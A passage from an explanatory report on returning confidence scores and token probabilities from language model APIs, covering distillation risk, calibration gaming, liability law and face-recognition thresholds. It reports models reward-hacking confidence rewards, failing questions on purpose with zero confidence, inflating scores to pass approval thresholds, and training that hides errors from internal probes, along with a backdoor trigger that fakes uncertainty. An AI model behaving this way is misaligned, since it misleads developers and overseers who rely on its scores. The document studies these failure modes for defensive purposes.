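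If logprobs had let Alibaba learn as much from half as many exchanges, it would have needed about 75 million fewer, saving about 25 days at its peak rate of almost 3 million a day. No experiment supports the figure of one half, and with only 5 or 20 alternatives the saving could be much smaller. A smaller campaign would also have been harder to detect, since Anthropic looks for large numbers of similar requests. Easier detection is a better argument for withholding logprobs than the extra exchanges a rival would need, because a provider that detects a campaign can stop it altogether.

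However, the companies could send tens of millions of requests, and they put much of their effort into extracting reasoning text, which logprobs on the visible answer would not have given them. A provider that returns those logprobs but hides the reasoning still withholds the material that proved most valuable in Anthropic's test.

Another form of distillation depends more directly on probabilities. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) mentions training in which the student generates answers and the teacher scores them. Scoring an answer token by token requires the teacher's probabilities for text it didn't generate. As explained earlier, current APIs return logprobs only for text that the provider's own model generates. A provider can keep that limit and still give developers the logprobs they want for catching errors.

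According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, companies that distill a model with permission can use its internal probabilities or hidden states, while those that do so without permission often have only indirect access (*Adversarial Distillation*, 2026). Giving API customers full distributions and hidden states would narrow that gap far more than giving them 20 logprobs per token. Withholding short lists of logprobs probably raises a rival's costs somewhat, but nothing in the public evidence suggests that it prevents copying.

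### Scores for whole answers and decision endpoints

A single score for an answer reveals much less than token probabilities. With 20 alternatives per token, a 500-token answer comes with 10,000 probabilities, each of which can help correct the student model. A score of 0.80 for the whole answer doesn't indicate which words to change.

A rival can still use the score to choose its training data. At the rates Alves and Vermeersch measured, a rival that collected 1,000 answers would have about 190 wrong ones. If it kept only the 621 answers that the internal probe scored highest, about 31 of those would be wrong.

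The risk is greater if the provider will score any text a customer submits. A rival could then train its own model by reinforcement learning, using the provider's model to grade the answers. Companies already do this with written grades. Anthropic caught DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers against set criteria, and Zhipu and Xiaomi using it to judge answers for their training data. Probabilities would make the grades finer, because two answers that both get a written "yes" could have different probabilities of "yes".

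Decision endpoints accept any text and are cheap enough for this purpose. At OpenAI's price of 10 cents per million input tokens, grading a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $200. To copy the endpoint's judgements on a simple task, a rival could label a million customer messages of 200 tokens each for $20, and would get a probability for every allowed category instead of a shortened list. Those labels would be enough to train a good classifier for those messages, but they wouldn't teach the student model to write software.

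Providers can limit this risk by choosing which model answers. A rival who uses OpenAI's Decisions API as a judge gets scores from GPT-6 Luna, not GPT-6.2 Astra. Scores from the strongest model would be more useful to a rival, especially for work such as legal advice, where checking an answer requires an expert. For coding and mathematics, which many of the campaigns targeted, a rival can often check answers by running tests or comparing them with known solutions.

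## How could the scores be gamed?

When developers use a confidence score to determine whether a product accepts an answer or sends it to a person, anyone who can influence the score has a reason to do so. Providers want their models to look reliable, developers want to automate more work, and users may want a particular decision.

### Tuning scores for public tests

A provider that advertises calibrated scores can support the claim with results on public tests, often reported as expected calibration error (ECE). But reporting the true chance of being right doesn't always give the best (lowest) ECE. Suppose a test has ten groups of ten answers, and the true chance of being right is 0.05 in the first group, 0.15 in the second, and so on up to 0.95. A model that reports these chances has an expected ECE of about 0.10, because the share of right answers in a group of ten rarely matches the true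 chance. A model that reports 0.50 for every answer has an expected ECE of about 0.03, because luck mostly averages out over 100 answers, even though its scores don't help anyone find errors.

*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) describes this weakness, in which a measure favours a less informative model because that model's probabilities are coarser. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) found that all the existing measures it examined for sequential forecasts could reward deliberately poor forecasts. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) constructs a measure that gives honest probabilities the best expected result when a test scores all its answers together. Buyers can also ask for the Brier score, which in the example is 0.17 for the honest model and 0.25 for the other. Larger tests help too, since the honest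 model's ECE approaches zero as the groups grow.

A provider can also make its scores look better without changing the model. Kim and Kang found that the same answers had an average token probability of 0.149 when measured after the bare question and 0.732 when measured after the prompt that had produced them. The second measurement was usually better calibrated where models got most questions right, but never where they got most wrong. A provider could publish whichever result looked better without saying which prompt it used. Developers can best protect themselves by testing the scores on their own labelled cases, because a provider can't tune its scores to data it has never seen.

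### Reporting false doubt

A company can also profit from confidence scores that are too low. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender labels their cases "uncertain" and sends them through a slow review that discourages many of them. Regulators see few rejections, and accuracy tests don't reveal the problem because the model's predictions are still correct.

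The researchers built models like this by training classifiers to give nearly even probabilities for a chosen group, with the right answer slightly higher. In the credit test, the group was people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home-improvement loan. The researchers aimed to give the right answer a probability of 0.60, which keeps the prediction correct but falls below any strict threshold.

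| Task | Share of data targeted | Accuracy, before and after | ECE, before and after | Calibration error in the affected score range | Time to check one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 5.3% | 97.6%, 97.6% | 0.033, 0.091 | 0.37 | 0.03 seconds |
| Objects in photos | 1.0% | 84.0%, 83.9% | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.58 | Under 333 seconds |
| Age from a face | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.33 | 333 seconds |
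| Loan repayment | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.11 | 0.42 seconds |
| Income | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.09 | 0.73 seconds |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the tests. ECE rose in all of them, but an auditor who saw only the final figure could miss the problem. After the manipulation, the income model's ECE was 0.023, lower than Jev's on public datasets. The error is much clearer in the range of scores that the manipulation affected.

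Confidential Guardian lets an auditor check this range without seeing the model. The auditor supplies labelled examples, and the company runs its model on them. The company first commits cryptographically to one model so that it can't switch to another during the audit. It then groups the predictions by confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each group. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it, lets the auditor confirm that the company did this correctly. The auditor learns only whether the gap between confidence and accuracy was within an agreed limit in every group.

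The check works only if the auditor's examples include enough people from the affected group, and detection became less reliable as the researchers removed them. A failed audit also doesn't prove bad intent, because a model can be badly calibrated by accident. The check can also be slow. Testing 1,000 examples would take about seven minutes for the loan model but nearly four days for the age model. The researchers did not test language models, and the method would probably be impractical for them at present because they are far larger.

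### Developers under pressure to automate

A developer with an automation target may lower the score threshold to meet it, regardless of the harm from errors. In Islam's test of Jev on banking messages, automating every answer instead of only those with a score of 1.0 would lower accuracy from 97.5% to 79.5%, and the added answers would be right only 67% of the time. Overall accuracy doesn't show this second figure, so developers should also measure accuracy on the cases that a lower threshold adds.

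Jev's average score was almost nine percentage points too high in the same test, so a developer shouldn't advertise a raw score as accuracy.

Scores can also become too high when a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Every score contains some error, and the highest of many scores is likely to have a large error in its favour. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the average overestimate for the best of $N$ answers as

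$$\sqrt{V(1-\lambda)}\;m_N$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the errors, measured in log-odds, $\lambda$ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality, and $m_N$ is the average of the highest value among $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for ten draws.

Suppose ten answers each have a 0.70 chance of being right and $V$ is 1. The answers don't differ in quality, so $\lambda$ is 0 and the overestimate is 1.54. This raises the log-odds from 0.85 to 2.39, so the highest score will typically be about 0.92, even though the chosen answer still has a 0.70 chance of being right.

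Choosing by confidence does help when the answers differ in quality. If quality varies as much as the errors do, $\lambda$ is 0.5. The chosen answer's typical chance of being right then rises from 0.70 to 0.87, but its score is about 0.95. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) found that a confidence measure based on the model's token probabilities could distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

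A developer can correct the overestimate by recalibrating on answers chosen by the same procedure. Asking more models to rate the answers helps less if the models share faults. Arbuzov calculates that twelve raters whose biases correlate at 0.9 remove about as much bias as 1.1 independent raters.

### Training a model to be confident

Training on confidence can have a similar effect. Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards a model for right answers, so someone or something has to check them. To avoid that checking, some researchers reward the model for being confident or for giving the same answer as most of its other attempts.

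This can work, at least for a while. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports better benchmark results across several families of models. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain both the gains and why they tend not to last. If the reward goes to the most common answer, and that answer has probability $p$, one full update would change its probability to

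$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. With $\beta = 1$, a probability of 0.60 rises to 0.80, then 0.92, then 0.97. Real training steps are smaller but go in the same direction. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so training strengthens correct and incorrect beliefs alike.

When He and colleagues trained a small model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, 22 of the runs only made it more certain of the answer it already preferred. On a larger set of problems, rewarding the majority answer at first worked as well as rewarding correct answers. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising, and even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 training steps.

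Some rewards also encouraged shortcuts. When the reward was the probability of the whole response, the model wrote responses that were too short, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy led to repetitive text.

*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that most of its models improved for only about 20 training steps before declining, sometimes to below their original level. Models already tuned to follow instructions gained little.

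*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a small model, after training on majority votes, answered "0" to unrelated science questions, even when its reasoning contained the right answer. It received the full reward because all its attempts agreed. A developer who resampled this model would see perfect agreement on a wrong answer.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about when training without known answers works. He et al. found that small training sets avoided the collapse. Whether or not training collapses, higher confidence is not evidence of improvement until someone has measured accuracy on labelled questions kept out of training.

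### Training against an internal probe

A provider could also reward a model for outputs that an internal probe classifies as reliable. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a training method that uses probes to find invented details and judge attempts to correct them. Training on such a reward can reduce the model's errors, or it can change the model's hidden states so that the probe no longer detects the errors, and the probe's score cannot distinguish the two.

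Training can also make a probe less accurate without targeting it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an experiment on four models in which probes fell to an average AUROC of 0.376, worse than chance, on unfamiliar subjects after ordinary reinforcement learning. It also cites work in which some types of probe stayed reliable despite deliberate attempts to defeat them.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) found a weakness that is easier to fix. Before further training, the paper fitted a probe to separate problems with derivable answers from those without. In runs where training taught the model to bluff, the probe still ranked the two types well (AUROC of about 0.90 to 0.99). But in the runs from one of the two starting models, even problems without a derivable answer got positive scores on average, which the original cut-off treated as "derivable". Providers therefore need to test a probe on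 labelled examples after each round of training, and may need to choose a new cut-off.

### Users and attackers

A user can benefit when a wrong answer gets a high score, because the product may then act on it without review. Someone who files a false insurance claim, for example, wants the model to classify it as genuine with high confidence. If the product shows the score, the user can keep rewording the claim until the score is high enough. Developers can make this harder by hiding the score and limiting repeated submissions.

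Most of the measured attacks have lowered confidence rather than raised it. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) reports that altered prompts reduced average stated confidence by up to 30%. In the worst case, they also changed every answer that had been right. Most of the defences tested were ineffective or made things worse. The main tests used GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 3 8B, so newer models may be more robust. Lowered scores could also do harm by overwhelming a product's reviewers with unnecessary cases.

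Extra text in a prompt can raise confidence even when nobody is trying to manipulate the model. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models gave their partial solutions the maximum confidence rating more often when the prompt included extra context.

Token probabilities can be gamed too. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) showed that someone who controls a model's training could plant a hidden trigger that makes the model look much less certain without changing its answer. Token probabilities also don't reliably show whether someone has told a model to answer falsely. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) found that such instructions sometimes changed token-level uncertainty, raising it in some models and lowering it in others.

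### Rewarding honest probabilities

A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, gives the best expected score when the reported probability matches the true one. If an answer has a 0.70 chance of being right, the expected Brier penalty for reporting $r$ is $(r-0.70)^2+0.21$. An honest report of 0.70 has an expected penalty of 0.21, while a report of 0.90 has an expected penalty of 0.25.

Another rule rewards the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) derives its best report by setting the slope of the expected reward to zero:

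$$\frac{d}{dr}\bigl[p\ln r+(1-p)\ln(1-r)\bigr]=\frac{p}{r}-\frac{1-p}{1-r}=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad r=p$$

A model can exploit these rules if it also chooses the answer. It can deliberately answer wrongly, report a confidence of 0, and get a perfect Brier score. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) saw accuracy fall almost to zero when they trained a small model with either rule as the only reward.

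*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) avoids this by adding one point for a right answer. A model with chance $p$ of being right that reports it honestly then expects a reward of

$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

which always increases with $p$, so the model does best by trying to answer correctly. If the Brier penalty counts double, the expected reward is $2p^2-p$, which is negative when $p$ is below 0.5. The model then does better by failing such questions on purpose with a confidence of 0. On the hardest questions in one of the datasets that Tan and colleagues used, accuracy was 21% with a reward for correctness alone, 20% with the single penalty and 10% with the double one.

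Approval thresholds can also give models a reason to exaggerate. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, consider a model that benefits when its score reaches a threshold $t$. If approval is worth $A$ and the Brier penalty has weight $w$, exaggerating pays when

$$A>w(t-p)^2$$

If the true chance is 0.75, the threshold is 0.90 and the weight is 1, approval only has to be worth more than 0.0225 for the best report to be exactly 0.90. A provider whose sales grow when customers automate more has a similar incentive to inflate scores. One remedy is to get the score from a separate assessor that gains nothing from approval.

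Detecting small exaggerations takes many observed outcomes. Under a bound from Lovén and colleagues, about 270 outcomes are enough to detect a score that is 0.15 too high, with a 5% risk of error in either direction. For a score that is 0.05 too high, the number is about 2,400. A change in the base rate can produce the same gap between scores and outcomes even when nobody has inflated the scores.

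Scoring rules work only where someone later learns whether the answer was right, as in forecasting. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained models with several such rules and improved both their Brier scores and calibration on 965 new questions.

In many products, the outcomes needed to detect gaming are missing. If people review only low-scoring cases, they don't see the errors among high-scoring ones, where exaggeration is rewarded. A lender doesn't learn whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid. The random checks of automated answers described earlier can fill the first gap. For the second, an auditor who suspects false doubt needs labelled examples from another source.

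### Would withholding scores stop the gaming?

If a provider withheld scores because of these risks, developers who need a score would still ask the model to state its confidence, and that figure can also mislead them. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence depended on the answer it had committed to and varied little with whether that answer was correct. When Kim and Kang supplied answers for models to rate, stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

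Providers, developers and users still have reasons to manipulate the result when the model states its confidence. Providers can influence stated confidence through training, developers can lower thresholds or pick the most confident answer, and users can change the text that the model reads. If the API also returned logprobs, developers could compare them with stated confidence and send cases to a person when the two conflict.

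## Who answers for an error when a score was given or withheld?

Suppose a developer uses a provider's model to run an app that answers questions about medicines. A parent asks how much of a painkiller a small child can take, the app gives twice the safe dose, and the child is harmed. The provider's system had estimated only a 0.35 chance that the answer was right. If the API returned that score and the app showed the answer anyway, the developer looks careless. If the provider withheld the score, the developer can argue that the provider failed to warn them.

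Courts have not yet settled who is liable for an error when a confidence score was given or withheld. The general rules on negligence and defective products are well established, but how they apply to these scores is still disputed.

### How a score changes what counts as careless

In US law, a company is negligent if it does not take reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand expressed the test as an inequality. A company should take a precaution when

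$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the chance of harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss. This is the same rule that set the review threshold earlier, where a review cost 2 and an error cost 20.

Suppose 95% of the app's answers are right. Without scores, the developer knows only that each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the expected loss is 0.05 × 20 = 1. A review costs 2, so skipping it is reasonable. With a score of 0.35, the expected loss on this answer is 0.65 × 20 = 13, and skipping the review is hard to defend. Receiving the score has raised the standard the developer has to meet, although the app and the answer are the same. Juries rarely calculate like this, and an injured child is a far greater loss than ten reviews, but a low score would still make skipping the review harder to defend.

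The developer could reply that the score was unreliable. If 93% of answers with scores near 0.35 had turned out to be right, the expected loss would be only 1.4, which is less than the cost of a review. But the developer needs records from its own labelled cases to show that ignoring the score was sensible.

A customer who chooses not to request scores could also be liable for an error. In 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, which would have picked up weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court did not accept common practice as an excuse. A court could apply the same reasoning to a customer who didn't request an inexpensive score that predicts errors well. The comparison is weaker if the score predicts errors poorly, and it fails if the provider doesn't offer one.

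### Whether the provider had to warn

Product liability in the US is mostly state law, so the details vary. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law that many courts follow, a product is defective if reasonable warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving them out made the product unsafe. The injured family would argue that the provider had a specific warning about this answer and withheld it.

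The provider could reply that it had warned developers that outputs can be wrong, as it probably had. The family would answer that a general warning doesn't identify the dangerous answer, while the score did. The provider could also argue that having a number inside its system doesn't mean it knew about an error. Millions of harmless answers have logprobs too, and those of a wrong answer can look just as certain. This argument is more convincing for raw logprobs than for an internal probe that the provider trained to detect errors and uses itself.

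The family would also have to show that the warning would have prevented the harm. If the developer sent every answer scored below 0.50 to a pharmacist, a returned score of 0.35 would probably have done so. If the developer had no reviewers and ignored scores on its other products, the link between the missing score and the harm is much weaker.

Under the component-supplier rule, the maker of a sound part is not liable merely because someone built a dangerous product with it. The maker can be liable if the part was defective, or if the maker played a substantial role in fitting the part into the product and this made the product defective. A provider that sells the same API to everyone has a better defence than one whose engineers helped design the medicines app.

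Under the learned-intermediary rule, which comes mainly from cases about prescription drugs, a drug company usually meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who knows the patient and decides what to prescribe. Some courts apply similar reasoning to suppliers that sell industrial materials to expert buyers. A provider could argue that the developer is in the doctor's position, since it knows who uses the app and what harm an error would do. But the defence depends on the warning reaching the intermediary, so a provider that withheld the score would struggle to argue that the developer should have acted on it.

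It is uncertain whether courts will extend these rules to language models. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character Technologies, which makes a chatbot app, after her son's suicide. The judge also let a claim proceed against Google as the maker of a component. The judge did not decide whether either company was to blame, and the ruling was not based on confidence scores.

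Two Senate bills introduced in 2025 would set clearer rules. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers for inadequate warnings. The RISE Act would protect AI companies from many lawsuits over professionals' use of their systems if the companies published documentation about how those systems work. This documentation covers the model as a whole, so a provider could publish it without returning a score for any answer. A California law in force since January 2026 bars companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system acted autonomously. Companies can still dispute who caused the harm, and a score would matter in that dispute.

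### Liability without carelessness in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products even if they were careful. It applies to products placed on the EU market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Apps and models already on sale remain under the 1985 directive, but an update that substantially modifies one can make it count as a new product.

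The new directive settles a long argument by defining software as a product, including software used over a network. It also treats companies that develop AI systems as manufacturers. The app's developer would be the manufacturer of the finished product, and the provider the manufacturer of a component. If a defective component made the app defective, the family could claim the full amount from either company.

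The family would first have to get past an exception in the directive, which does not treat information as a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that printing a harmful health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. The tip told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours, when the correct time was minutes. The developer could argue that the wrong dose is information too. The family could reply that the app generated the dose by running software, and that the directive covers damage that software causes "through its execution". The directive does not specify which argument should succeed for a chatbot.

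The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm: death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and damage to data that isn't used for work at all. Pure financial loss and discrimination do not trigger liability under it. An investor who loses money on bad advice from an AI system would need to rely on another law, whatever score the advice had.

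A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can rightly expect. Warnings count as part of a product's presentation, but they can't make an otherwise defective product safe. So a notice in the app that "AI can make mistakes" would not be enough by itself. The same reasoning suggests that a provider can't make a dangerous model safe just by attaching a low score to its output.

A returned score still affects how the two companies can defend themselves:

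| Rule in the directive | If the API returned the score | If the provider withheld the score |
|---|---|---|
| A component maker is not liable if it proves that the design of the finished product caused the defect | The provider can point to an app that displayed low-scoring answers without review | The provider must show some other fault in the app's design |
| A third party's act does not reduce liability for a defective product | If the model was defective, the developer's neglect does not protect the provider from the family's claim | The same rule applies, with less neglect to point to |
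| A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence | The developer's records may show that it received the score | The provider may have to disclose the score if it kept it |

No court has yet ruled under the new directive, so these applications are still arguments. They suggest, though, that returning scores helps a provider. A developer's neglect of the scores doesn't excuse a defective model, but the provider can cite it to argue that the model was sound and the app was badly designed.

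A provider that withholds a score from the API may still have to disclose it in court. Once a claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can require the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The defendant may also have to create new documents by compiling or classifying evidence it has. It is unclear whether this could include running the model again to recover a score that wasn't saved.

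These rules could discourage providers from saving scores, but having no records would not always help them. A court must presume a defect or its causal link to the harm when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. One example of such difficulty in the directive is having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. A provider without records would also have less evidence to rebut the presumption.

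Some parts of the directive favour providers that withhold scores. A product isn't defective just because a better one exists, so the family can't win merely by showing that a rival's API returns scores. Selling a score can also create a new risk. When a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, a court must consider any failure to prevent it. A service sold specifically to catch dangerous medical answers could face that test if it gave the wrong dose a score of 0.99. A general decision endpoint is less likely to face it, because customers also use it for other tasks, such as sorting mail.

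### Does any rule require a score for each answer?

The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. It uses some terms differently from the API business. Under the Act, the company that builds a hiring tool is the tool's "provider", even if it rents the underlying model, and the employer that uses the tool is the "deployer".

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 13*). The instructions must include the system's level of accuracy (European Commission, *Article 13*). The provider of a hiring tool could meet that accuracy requirement with a figure for the whole system, such as 92% on a described test. Deployers could not tell from that figure which applicants the tool had probably misjudged.

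Other articles come closer without requiring a score:

| Part of the AI Act | Main duty | Could a developer use it to ask for scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output, avoid relying on it too much and override it | Yes, as one way to support oversight |
| Article 15 | High-risk systems need appropriate accuracy, with the measures stated in the instructions | Only indirectly, since the measures describe the system |
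| Article 25 | Suppliers of components for high-risk systems must agree in writing to give the builder the necessary information and technical access | Yes, and this is the best basis for a request |
| Article 53 and Annex XII | Providers of general-purpose models must document their models' capabilities and limits for companies that build on them | Only for general information about reliability |

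Under Article 25, the maker of a hiring tool could argue that it can't meet its own duties on accuracy and oversight without uncertainty signals from the model. The provider could reply that testing the finished tool is enough, or that logprobs would reveal trade secrets, which Article 25 protects. Nothing in the text settles that disagreement, and none of these articles mentions a confidence score for each answer.

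The law firm Steptoe reports that amendments made in 2026 delayed the duties on high-risk systems, including those in Articles 13, 14, 15 and 25. The duties will now apply from December 2, 2027, to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses (Annex III), and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The chapter containing Article 53 has applied since August 2, 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, and the power to fine providers of general-purpose models took effect a year later.

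American rules for medical software also focus on whether people can judge a recommendation. A 2016 law exempts some software for health professionals from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for its advice. A doctor who sees a score of 0.35 knows to be careful but not why, so the score alone wouldn't satisfy this condition. The exemption wouldn't cover an app for parents. In January 2025 draft guidance on medical devices that use AI, the FDA recommended telling users about a device's performance and limitations. FDA guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer can describe overall performance without giving a score for each result.

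### Amazon, the ACLU and the 80% threshold

When a provider returns a score, these laws also leave mostly open who decides how high it must be. Amazon faced this question in 2018 over Rekognition, a service that compares faces and returns a similarity score from 0 to 100. The customer sets a threshold, which was 80 by default, and the service reports pairs that score above it as matches.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition, at its default confidence threshold, to compare every member of Congress with 25,000 public arrest photos. Snow (2018), in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, reported that Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members to people who had been arrested. Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress.

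Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold too low. A spokesperson quoted in Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) called 80% acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals", but said Amazon advised police to use at least 95%. The next day, Matt Wood, who ran Amazon's work on deep learning, recommended at least 99% for police. He said Amazon had repeated the test at 99% with about 850,000 faces and found no false matches, according to CCTV User Group's *Amazon advises 99 per cent facial recognition confidence threshold for law enforcement* (2018).

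The ACLU replied that Amazon had never asked what the test was for. Every customer got the same 80% default, and Amazon's website showed 80% in an example of verifying people's identities. The ACLU argued that Amazon had in effect admitted its product was "dangerous out of the box". It added that a higher threshold would not make police use of face recognition acceptable, because accurate surveillance could also threaten civil liberties.

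Amazon's advice had not been consistent. *About-Face*, a timeline by the Project On Government Oversight, says that an earlier Amazon blog post, published with a police customer, used an 85% threshold in an example of finding suspects. The customer, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, told reporters in early 2019 that it did not use a threshold at all, according to Gizmodo's *Defense of Amazon’s Face Recognition Tool Undermined*. Its system showed investigators the five closest faces, however low their scores. Amazon had helped design the system and said that using a threshold below 99% wasn't irresponsible. It later returned to recommending 99%.

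The sheriff's office had a practical reason not to follow the stricter advice. One of its slides showed a correct match with a score of 96.03, which a threshold of 99 would have hidden. Investigators treated the results as leads, and office policy barred enforcement action based on a lead alone. Missing a suspect would harm their work in a way that Amazon's zero-error test did not measure.

### Who is better placed to choose

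A provider can't pick one threshold for everyone, because a person's chance of being falsely matched depends on how many photos they are compared with. In the ACLU's test, the service compared 535 people with 25,000 photos, or about 13.4 million pairs. It made 28 false matches, which is only about two per million pairs, but about 5% of the people got one.

A higher threshold doesn't remove this problem. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a laboratory test of a later version of Rekognition, with clear, well-lit photos and a threshold of 95. In the demographic group with the most false matches, the service wrongly matched about 1.2 pairs per million. If that rate held, a search of 850,000 faces would produce about one false match on average. A phone that compares its user with one stored face would almost never make that mistake at the same threshold.

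Only the customer knows how many faces it will search and what it will do with a match, which supports Amazon's view that customers should choose the threshold. In later documentation, Amazon tells them to choose it by labelling pairs from their own photos and trying different settings, much as developers can do with a language model's scores. AWS also warns in *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* that a similarity of 99% does not guarantee a match.

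However, Amazon chose the default, and it knew better than a new customer what a score of 80 meant. Many customers keep default settings, so whoever chooses the default also influences how many errors those customers see. A language model provider makes a similar choice when its example code accepts any answer with a probability above 0.90. It could reduce the risk by requiring developers to set a threshold before the service works, or by suggesting different starting thresholds for different uses.

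Wood suggested another answer, that the government should specify the confidence level for police. A legal minimum would stop a department from lowering the threshold to get more leads. But a fixed number would mean different things for databases of different sizes, and a company could meet it by changing how it calculates its score. A limit on the share of wrong matches, measured on a department's own searches, would be harder to evade.

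Amazon eventually imposed a moratorium on the disputed use, police face matching with Rekognition in criminal investigations. No court decided whether the 80% default was defective or whether a police force that kept it would be careless.

### A company that withheld scores from its own staff

In a later US case, the FTC (2023), the consumer protection agency, alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in its stores to find people it suspected of shoplifting. According to the complaint, the system gave each match a confidence score and alerted staff if the score exceeded a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors. The alerts generally left out the score, so employees could not tell a strong match from a weak one.

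According to the complaint, matches with low scores were more likely to be false and were significantly more common in stores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group. Rite Aid did not change its policies in response. Over five days, one person's entry in the database set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores. Staff followed customers, searched them or told them to leave because of false matches. *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (Bedoya, 2023) describes how an employee stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

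Rite Aid settled and accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance, so the complaint's claims remain allegations. The missing scores were one of many alleged failings, along with poor photos and a lack of testing. Showing the scores might not have been enough, since people often misjudge when to trust a machine. Bedoya also mentioned a skating rink that turned away a teenager after a false match with 97% confidence. Still, the FTC treated the scores as evidence of a problem that Rite Aid could have noticed and corrected.

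The contract from one of Rite Aid's vendors made no promises about accuracy and rejected responsibility for false identifications. The FTC sued Rite Aid, not the vendor, and cited the disclaimer when it argued that Rite Aid had failed to ask how well the system worked. Companies that sell language models use similar terms. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms for business customers made the customer responsible for checking whether outputs were suitable and for using human review where appropriate. A developer who accepts such terms and then ignores a low score would struggle to blame the provider.

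Those terms bind the developer but not the child harmed by the medicines app. Under the EU's new directive, neither company can use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. The contract may still affect which company finally pays, because a company that has compensated the family can try to recover money from the other under national law. The directive lets small software companies agree with their customers to rule out such claims, but the large providers would not qualify. If the medicines app's developer paid the family first, it would want the provider's record of the 0.35 score to support its claim against the provider.

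## Which forms of access lie between everything and nothing?

A provider could return something between every probability its model computes and text alone, such as a few token probabilities, a single score or a simple warning. It could also give the most detailed numbers only to customers it has vetted. How much detail is enough depends on what the numbers are for, and the people who have argued publicly for more openness have different uses in mind.

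### What the advocates of openness ask for

Rosenblat makes the broadest request in *Don't Blame the Model*, a 2026 essay republished by O'Reilly. *Don't Blame the Model* argues that people blame models for failures that partly come from the API. Rosenblat asks providers to show the model's reasoning in full and to return at least the 20 most likely tokens at every position, including in the reasoning. Rosenblat also wants developers to be able to write the start of a model's answer and restrict the rest to any pattern they define, such as legal chess moves. Because many customers need only a simple chat interface, Rosenblat suggests a separate, more advanced endpoint. OpenAI and Google already run more than one interface each, and Rosenblat says that showing logprobs would cost "almost nothing".

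Rosenblat accepts that logprobs would speed up distillation, but argues that developers working in medicine or law need tools for finding errors. The request for logprobs on the reasoning is the hardest to reconcile with the distillation risk. Ma and colleagues found that these probabilities predict errors better than those in the final answer, but a list of the most likely tokens would reveal most of the reasoning text, which the companies copying Claude worked hard to obtain. A provider could instead return the logprob of each reasoning token without naming the token. This would let the developer see whether the model's confidence rose or fell without giving rivals the reasoning text to train on.

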